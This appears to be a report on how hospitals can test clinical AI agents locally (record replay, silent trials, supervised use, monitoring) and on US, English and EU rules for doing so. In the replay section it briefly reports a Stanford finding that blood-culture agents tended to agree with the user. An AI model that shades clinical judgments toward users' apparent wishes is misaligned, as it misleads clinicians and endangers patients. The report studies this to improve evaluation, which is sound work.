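A small local test can find frequent failures but is likely to miss rare ones. If a missing laboratory code makes an agent fail in 10% of cases, a hospital that tries 30 cases has a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.9³⁰). The same test would almost certainly miss an error that happens once in a thousand cases. A small hospital can therefore test for the frequent failures that its own rules and records cause, and rely on results pooled across hospitals for the rare ones.

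Hospitals could also share the work of testing. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* discusses a central programme that would collect data from many institutions and test products for all of them. It cites Victoria, Australia, where a committee managed data collection and validation when public hospitals introduced a radiotherapy planning tool.

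### Has anyone run the same agent at several hospitals?

There seems to be no published study in which researchers connected one unchanged agent to the record systems of several independent hospitals, let it prepare orders, and compared the results. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) describes a review of 43 studies of healthcare agents, most of which took place in simulations or laboratories. All of PhysicianBench's cases come from Stanford, and Yang and colleagues left testing their skill-writing agent at several hospitals for future work. Penda's assistant ran at 16 clinics, but they all belong to one network and use the same record software.

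The closest study of a language model covers two American hospitals, though the system makes predictions and is not a full agent. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict which patients sent home from the emergency department would return and need admission within nine days. The model first summarised how ill each patient was, then estimated the risk. They tested it on 100,000 visits at Weill Cornell in New York and 10,000 at Vanderbilt in Tennessee, and compared it with conventional models trained at each hospital.

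| | Weill Cornell | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Best commercial language model | 0.746 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.789 (GPT-5 mini) |
| Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model | 0.713 | 0.730 |
| Best conventional model | 0.723 | 0.799 |

We can't learn much about transfer from the commercial models because each hospital used a different one. Only Qwen3-8B ran at both. Its AUROC was similar at the two hospitals, but a manager would draw different conclusions because at Weill Cornell it came within 0.01 of the best conventional model, while at Vanderbilt it was 0.07 behind a simple statistical model that costs almost nothing to run. Liu and colleagues think that Vanderbilt's coded data already contained most of the useful information, leaving less for a language model to add from the notes. The Vanderbilt sample had only 106 return admissions, so the gap could also be due to chance. The comparison uses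 Qwen's best settings at each hospital, so it isn't a strict test of an unchanged system.

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports tests in China of a group of cooperating language models that recommends emergency treatment for strokes. The tests used past and new patients from several centres, plus published case reports. The system chose treatments that matched guidelines more often, and doctors who used it made more accurate decisions, especially junior doctors and those who weren't stroke specialists. This is some of the best evidence so far that such a system can be useful at more than one site. But recommending a treatment is a narrower job than finding data in a hospital's records and placing an order, so the study doesn't test many of the things that differ between hospitals.

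Two other studies claim little about how their agents would perform elsewhere. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* describes an agent that reads the long records of people with myeloma, a blood cancer. When run without adaptation on patients from MIMIC, the agent still did better than the other methods, but with only 20 patients the confidence intervals all overlapped, and the paper does not claim this as external validation. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes an agent that searches notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. It was tested in a silent trial and a randomised study with users, but all within one health system whose notes have their own templates and vocabulary. The paper calls external validation the most important open question.

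Running that agent on 884 notes in the silent trial cost about $18.50. Repeating such a test at another hospital would mainly require clinicians' time to check the answers.

### Testing an agent in stages

A hospital can test an agent locally before it affects patient care. Youssef and colleagues suggest testing a model on past data and then running it silently. Because an agent takes actions, it also needs a period of supervised use, and then monitoring for as long as it runs.

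In a **record replay**, staff give the agent past cases, with each record cut off at the moment when someone had to decide. For potassium, they might choose 100 low results and add the awkward cases described above. The cut-off has to be strict, because a note written the next morning could reveal what the night doctor did. Staff should phrase the requests as they would on the ward. Rodriguez-Nava, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record*, tested agents at Stanford that judged whether blood cultures were appropriate. The agents had high sensitivity but low specificity, and their results depended on how the request was worded and on their tendency to agree with the user.

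Replay can show whether the agent found the right result and followed the protocol, but can't directly show what would have happened to the patient. If a nurse gave 40 mEq and the agent would have waited, the later reading of 3.9 reflects the nurse's decision. *AI as an intervention* recommends statistical methods that use past decisions to estimate the results of a different policy. These methods work only if staff sometimes treated similar patients as the agent would have.

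The next step is a **silent trial**, in which the agent runs on live cases while staff can't see its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that there are no formal guidelines for these trials, and according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, an international project called CANAIRI is writing some. A silent trial can reveal problems that don't show up in a cleaned set of past cases, such as results that arrive late or a server that slows down at shift changes. It can also show how often the agent would interrupt staff, and whether it does worse for some groups of patients, which *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends checking.

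Hospitals already test systems simpler than AI agents locally before clinicians see the output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes software in the UK's National Health Service that at first ran without showing radiologists its results. The hospital used those results to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents.

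A silent trial has an extra limitation when it tests an agent. The agent can draft a potassium order but isn't allowed to send it, so the trial can't show how it would handle later steps, such as a pharmacist's query or a potassium level that fails to rise. A simulated record system could test some of those steps.

**Supervised use.** Staff now see the agent's drafts and approve, change or reject them. A high approval rate is hard to interpret, because the drafts may be good or the staff may have stopped reading them. *Generating Real‐World Evidence* makes this point about predictive models and recommends a randomised comparison where possible. A hospital could switch the agent on in randomly chosen weeks, then compare the weeks with and without it on how long patients wait for potassium and how many end up with too much.

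After launch, the hospital keeps checking a sample of cases and needs a way to switch the agent off or return to an earlier version. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) examined 49 studies of healthcare agents and found that few reported how often alarms detected a drop in performance or how often anyone went back to an earlier version. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* found plenty of advice to monitor AI but no settled standards for how bad a result should be before someone acts. A hospital would do well to set that threshold before launch, when nobody is relying on the agent yet.

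### What 300 cases without an error prove

Suppose the agent handles 300 cases under supervision without a serious error. The true error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate each case has a 99% chance of going well, so the chance that all 300 do is:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

A run of luck like this would be unusual but quite possible. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if nothing has gone wrong in n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3 ÷ n, or 1% for 300 cases. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that puts 100 patients with possible heart attacks in ordinary beds without heart monitors. If none of them comes to harm, the risk could still be as high as 3%. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without an error.

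The rule assumes that someone would have noticed any error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. If the people checking an agent's work catch only half of its serious errors, an agent with 300 apparently clean cases could still have a serious error rate as high as about 2%. Similar cases also provide less evidence than varied ones, because an agent that handles one simple case correctly will probably handle the next fifty like it.

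The result is even weaker evidence about a hospital with different patients. With a 90/10 mix, only 30 of the 300 cases are complex, and finding no errors in 30 cases is consistent with an error rate of nearly 10%. If the agent made all its errors in complex cases, a 9.5% error rate in those cases would mean about 1% overall at the hospital that ran the test, but 3.8% at the hospital with the 60/40 mix. A hospital can learn more from the same amount of work by testing a larger share of complex cases than it normally sees and weighting the results with the transport formula.

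### When the test goes out of date

Each of these results describes one version of an agent working under one set of rules, and agents change. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Canvas Medical's Hyperscribe, which listens to consultations and updates the patient's chart. Twenty clinicians wrote marking schemes for 823 cases, and the median score rose from 84% to 95% over seven versions. The company tested its own product, but there is little reason to doubt that the versions behaved differently. An update can raise the average and still break something that used to work, so a hospital should rerun its own cases after each one. This is easier at a hospital like Hokkaido, which runs its own copy of the model and decides when to replace it, than at one using a cloud model that the developer may change.

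A system can also become wrong without changing, as the London potassium guideline showed. Better care can cause this too. EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. It still ranked patients about as well as before, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed the problem.

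A protocol change needs a smaller retest than a new model does. If the potassium threshold moves from 4.5 to 3.6, staff can correct the expected answers in their replay cases and rerun the cases near the threshold. A new model could behave differently on any case, so staff would have to rerun them all and probably repeat part of the silent trial.

Frequent updates also limit how much any one hospital can learn about an agent's error rate. If an agent handles 50 potassium cases a week and gets a new model every three months, the hospital sees about 650 cases per version. Even if all of them went well, the error rate could still be almost 0.5%. Twenty hospitals using the same version would see 13,000 cases. If all of those went well, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to about 0.02%, provided that the agent's error rates are similar at all twenty.

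## Who has to show that an agent works in a particular hospital?

No federal rule in the United States requires anyone to test an AI agent on a particular hospital's patients before the hospital starts using it. In England the hospital must write its own safety case, and European Union law will give hospitals their own duties from 2028, but neither requires a hospital to measure how often the agent is right.

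A company might sell many hospitals an agent that reads a patient's potassium result, applies the hospital's protocol and drafts an order for a clinician to sign. The agent runs on another developer's language model. The company knows the software, but only the hospital knows its own protocol, record codes and night staffing. The hospital often can't see which model the agent runs on.

### When is a potassium agent a medical device?

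In the United States, the maker's duties depend on whether the agent counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted decision support software that meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out. Roughly, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must support a professional's decision, and must let the professional review the basis for its advice instead of relying mainly on the advice itself. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The FDA issued it on January 29 to replace a version from January 6. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the January 6 version never specifically mentions AI, although the head of the FDA presented it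 as a way to promote innovation in AI.

The potassium agent could well qualify for the exemption. CITI Program, a training provider, lists order sets aligned to guidelines among the software that typically counts as support. If the agent displays the potassium result, the kidney test and the relevant lines of the protocol beside its draft, a doctor can check the draft in a few seconds. Software outside the device definition doesn't have to meet the FDA's requirements before or after sale, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). If the agent qualifies, the company wouldn't have to give the FDA any evidence.

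But an agent can easily lose the exemption. If it sent the order itself, it would be doing more than supporting a decision. Software for time-critical decisions is also still regulated, and the law firm Covington (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't define "time-critical". The same agent would handle a potassium of 3.3 at noon on a general ward, which is probably not time-critical, and a potassium of 2.9 at 3 a.m. in a patient with an irregular heartbeat, which probably is.

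Drafting only one order raises a further difficulty. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. At a potassium level of 3.3, Houston Methodist's ward protocol allows potassium by mouth or by vein. An agent that offered only tablets might fall outside this policy there, but within it at a hospital whose protocol allowed only tablets. A company selling to both would be wise to show every option the protocol allows.

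If the agent is a device, the maker must give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective for the patients it is meant for. The evidence doesn't have to include patients from the hospital that buys the device. A later change to the model that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA review, but under rules that Congress added in 2022, the maker can avoid this by getting a "predetermined change control plan" approved in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will test each one and what result it must reach, and assesses the risks. The FDA's guidance on these plans allows for changes that differ from site to site, so a plan could in principle cover fitting the agent to each hospital. Covering a new model from an outside developer would be harder, because the maker can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet. The maker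 could still commit to a fixed set of tests that any new model would have to pass.

### A label that ends on December 28

Until now, a hospital could learn something about many exempt tools from a federal disclosure rule. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification program for record software, and more than 96% of US hospitals use certified software, according to National Law Review. Since January 2025, developers of certified records that supplied a predictive tool have had to make 31 facts about it available to users, such as who paid for it, how they validated it and how they would monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists the tool's unintended uses and descriptions of its training and test data among the required facts. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

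ONC has repealed both requirements in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), usually called HTI-5. The rule appeared on October 28, 2026, and takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC had first proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria. It removed 14 and revised seven, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still repealed the label requirement.

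Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the dispute. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance work discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most commenters opposed the change. Some replied that the label was mainly for the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety, so it hardly mattered whether clinicians read it during care.

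The commenters have the better argument. A description of training data is useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy an agent, even if it is no use to a doctor about to sign a potassium order. Leaving safety to the FDA also doesn't work for tools exempt from its review. Still, hospitals have lost only limited protection. The rule made developers disclose how they had tested a tool but set no minimum result, and it applied only to tools that came with the certified record. An agent bought separately and connected through FHIR needed no label.

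The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A potassium agent could come under the rule if it relied on the usual estimate of kidney function, which uses age and sex. But the rule doesn't require hospitals to show that the agent works, and giving every patient the wrong dose would not be discrimination.

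### What accreditors ask of hospitals

The clearest American call for local testing comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group whose members include health systems and technology companies. Their September 2025 guidance on using AI responsibly advises hospitals to find out from a vendor how it tested a tool and whether it validated the tool on patients like their own. It also advises them to keep monitoring tools after launch, more closely for those nearer to decisions about care, and to report safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them.

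This is sensible advice for the potassium agent, which is very close to a decision about care. But the guidance is voluntary, and a hospital can ignore it without losing its accreditation. Each hospital also has to decide for itself how many cases to test and how many errors are too many.

Accreditors and Medicare are stricter about the protocol than about whether the agent follows it. They require formal approval and regular review of standing orders, so the hospital has to justify a threshold such as 3.5, but it doesn't have to check that the agent applies it.

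### England's two safety cases

England divides the work between the maker and the hospital through two standards, which NHS England treats as mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 applies to whoever makes health software, and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts it into use. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk. Each keeps a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how severe and likely the harm would be, and what reduces the risk. Each then writes a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

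The maker of the potassium agent might log hazards such as reading a withdrawn result, missing a dose already on order, or calculating the dose wrongly. The hospital would start from the maker's safety case and add its own hazards, including some the maker could hardly have known about. The London intensive care unit gives intravenous potassium only through a central line, so one hazard there would be a draft for a drip in the arm. Another would be a draft that reaches a doctor who is busy on another floor.

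When the company changes the model, it must review its safety case, and the hospital must review its own before using the new version. When the hospital changes its protocol, as the London unit did in July 2025, the hospital is responsible for the review. These rules fit the way agents fail better than American law does, because they require someone to consider the software and the hospital together.

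A safety case can rest too much on argument and too little on measurement. DCB0160 calls for the hospital to check that its safeguards work, but it doesn't set a number of local cases to test or a maximum error rate. One hospital could replay 500 potassium results, while another could write that "a doctor reviews every order" and test very little. The 2018 editions of the standards were also written for conventional software, which changes when someone installs a new version. A cloud model can change without anyone at the hospital knowing, unless the contract requires the company to tell them. NHS England has since begun reviewing both standards.

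### Europe's duties for hospitals

The same agent would be more likely to be regulated in the European Union. Under EU device law, software that provides information for treatment decisions generally needs approval from an independent body before sale, even if a doctor makes the final decision. The EU's AI Act builds on this by classing AI in such devices as "high-risk".

The Act calls the maker the "provider" and the hospital the "deployer". The provider must test the system and use data that reflect the setting where it will operate, including its geography. This could mean hospitals in southern Europe, but it doesn't mean each hospital that buys the agent. The deployer has to:

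- use the system according to the provider's instructions
- assign trained and competent people to oversee it
- make sure that the data it feeds in are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them
- monitor the system, report serious incidents, and stop using it if it appears dangerous
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months

The duty about input data comes closest to requiring a local test. If a hospital's laboratory files potassium under a code that the agent doesn't recognise, the hospital is arguably failing in this duty, and it would need to try the agent on its own records to discover the mismatch.

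These duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but an amendment agreed in 2026 delayed them to August 2, 2028. Systems already on sale by then will be mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Commission has also proposed looser rules for medical devices, including their overlap with the AI Act, so the duties could change again before 2028.

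A hospital can also become a provider without meaning to, because anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Replacing one potassium protocol with another should not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned for hospitals to do it. Training the model further on the hospital's own orders might count, which is another reason to keep local rules in documents instead of in the model.

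### What nobody has to test

The table applies each set of rules to the potassium agent.

| | US, exempt from device rules | US, medical device | England | EU, from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test before use | Nobody, under federal law | Maker | Maker and hospital must each make a safety case | Maker, with an independent review |
| On whose patients | None specified | Patients like those it is meant for | None specified | Patients in similar settings |
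| Who must act if the model changes | Nobody, unless a contract says so | Maker, under its plan or through a new review | Maker, then hospital | Maker |
| Who must act if the protocol changes | Hospital, for the protocol only | Hospital, for the protocol only | Hospital, including the agent's safety | Hospital, within the maker's instructions |

In all four columns, no one has to run the model with the hospital's own codes and protocol on that hospital's patients and count the errors. Yet most of the failures from earlier sections arise in that combination. A maker could test carefully on one hospital's patients, and the buyer could properly approve its protocol, without either noticing that the agent can't find the laboratory's potassium results.

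No one has to measure how well clinicians catch the agent's mistakes either, even though the American exemption depends on their being able to. The law requires that the software be intended to let a professional review the basis for its advice. The software still meets that condition if a doctor signs its drafts without reading them.

A record of human review can show how often clinicians overrule an AI. In a Medicare pilot in six states, companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic, citing records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, as well as later news reports, reports that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and that 84% were approved after clinicians reviewed them. So the clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI hadn't. A buyer would want to know this rate because the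 companies earn part of their pay from savings on denials. A hospital could keep a similar record of potassium drafts, noting which ones clinicians changed and why.

### A minimum standard for the model

Epstein, who wrote the AusClinBench test of Australian rules, proposes that regulators treat the language model as an "ingredient" of a clinical product. Australia already regulates some medicines this way, allowing them to contain only ingredients on a permitted list. Under the proposal, a model would need to reach a minimum accuracy on national rules and stay below a maximum rate of confident errors before a company could build it into a product for clinics. Companies could choose any model that passed.

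The test is attractive because one body could run it once for the whole country. In Epstein's experience, small clinics are rarely told what model their software uses, but they would at least know that the model had met a standard. The test would also be quick to repeat when a new model came out.

Epstein acknowledges that independent clinicians would still have to review the answers, some organisation would have to keep the questions secret and update them, and someone would have to set the pass mark before seeing any results. The last condition matters because Epstein raised the pass mark from 90% to 95% after the results were in. Epstein also runs a consultancy that could sell advice on checking clinical AI, and discloses that a verdict of "models fail" would keep the project going.

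The test would also need to be much bigger. Under its current rule, a model passes only if the whole confidence interval for its score is above 95%. With 137 scored questions, a model would have to get at least 136 right. The best model got 127, which was neither a pass nor a clear fail. At that rate, it would take about 350 questions to show that the model was below the standard. If the answer key had been wrong on two of the questions the model got right, its result would have been a clear fail, and the key has already contained at least one mistake.

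A more basic objection is that hospitals have their own rules, which can differ from national ones. A model could correctly apply every Australian vaccine schedule and drug subsidy rule and still give 60 mEq of potassium on a ward where the protocol sets the dose at 40 mEq. No national test can include every hospital's protocol, but it could check whether a product follows the rules a hospital supplies. Examiners could give each product several invented potassium protocols, with different doses, exclusions and points at which to call a doctor, and check whether it followed the one in force.

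The other objection is that the software around a model can matter more than the model. Epstein found that supplying the rule changed a model's accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. Kimi K2.6 was of little use on Hokkaido's documents without search but very good with it. A standard based on what models remember might have banned Kimi K2.6 and approved a stronger model in a product with a poor search tool, which could have been worse for patients. Epstein accepts that a model standard can't replace an evaluation of the product.

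Given these objections, it would be better to test whole products, with their search tools switched on, than models alone. The Australian questions and the limit on confident errors would still be useful for this. Testing a model alone makes most sense for products that answer from memory, and it is hard to justify building products that answer questions about national rules that way.

### Who pays when a hospital has nobody to do the testing?

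Local testing is a heavy burden for small hospitals because it takes nearly as many hours there as at large ones. Stanford's audit took nearly 60 hours per model. At that pace, an agent that changed models four times a year would need about 230 hours of testing a year. That is less than half an hour per bed at a 500-bed hospital, but more than nine hours per bed at a hospital with 25 beds, the most a critical access hospital can have. Repeat tests should be faster because the cases already exist, but someone still has to judge the answers.

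The American repeal makes things worse for these hospitals by shifting work from software developers to them. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the government values the savings from HTI-5 at $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year. Those savings go to developers, who don't have to pass any on. Even if they were divided among the roughly 6,000 US hospitals, each would get about $18,000 a year, less than the $23,000 that 230 hours of testing would cost at $100 an hour. Most of the rule also has nothing to do with AI.

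Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and ask for them again at every model update. A large hospital group can insist on this, but a 25-bed hospital buying a standard product probably can't unless it buys jointly with others. The small hospital's staff would also need to know how to use the information.

In June 2026, officials at the Department of Health and Human Services reported that health organisations wanted help with governing AI and evaluating tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). Four months later, the department finalised the repeal of the label.

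The rules in England and the EU don't solve the funding problem either. An English hospital has to pay for its clinical safety officer's time from its own budget, and the EU's duties for deployers are the same for small hospitals as for large ones. A hospital that can't afford to carry out its duties properly may copy the maker's paperwork instead.

Splitting the bill according to who causes the work would be fairer. Makers could pay for retesting when they change the model, since they choose when to change it and profit from the sale. They shouldn't choose the test cases or grade the answers, because they have an interest in passing. A regional body, funded by governments or by hospitals together, could maintain the shared test cases suggested in the previous section and send staff to help small hospitals run them. Each hospital would then pay only for a few hours of its own clinicians'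 and pharmacists' time.

A hospital that can't manage even that could still give an agent a smaller task, such as listing patients whose low potassium nobody has treated. A nurse would still set the dose using the written protocol. A patient the agent missed would be no worse off than before, as long as staff kept checking results themselves.
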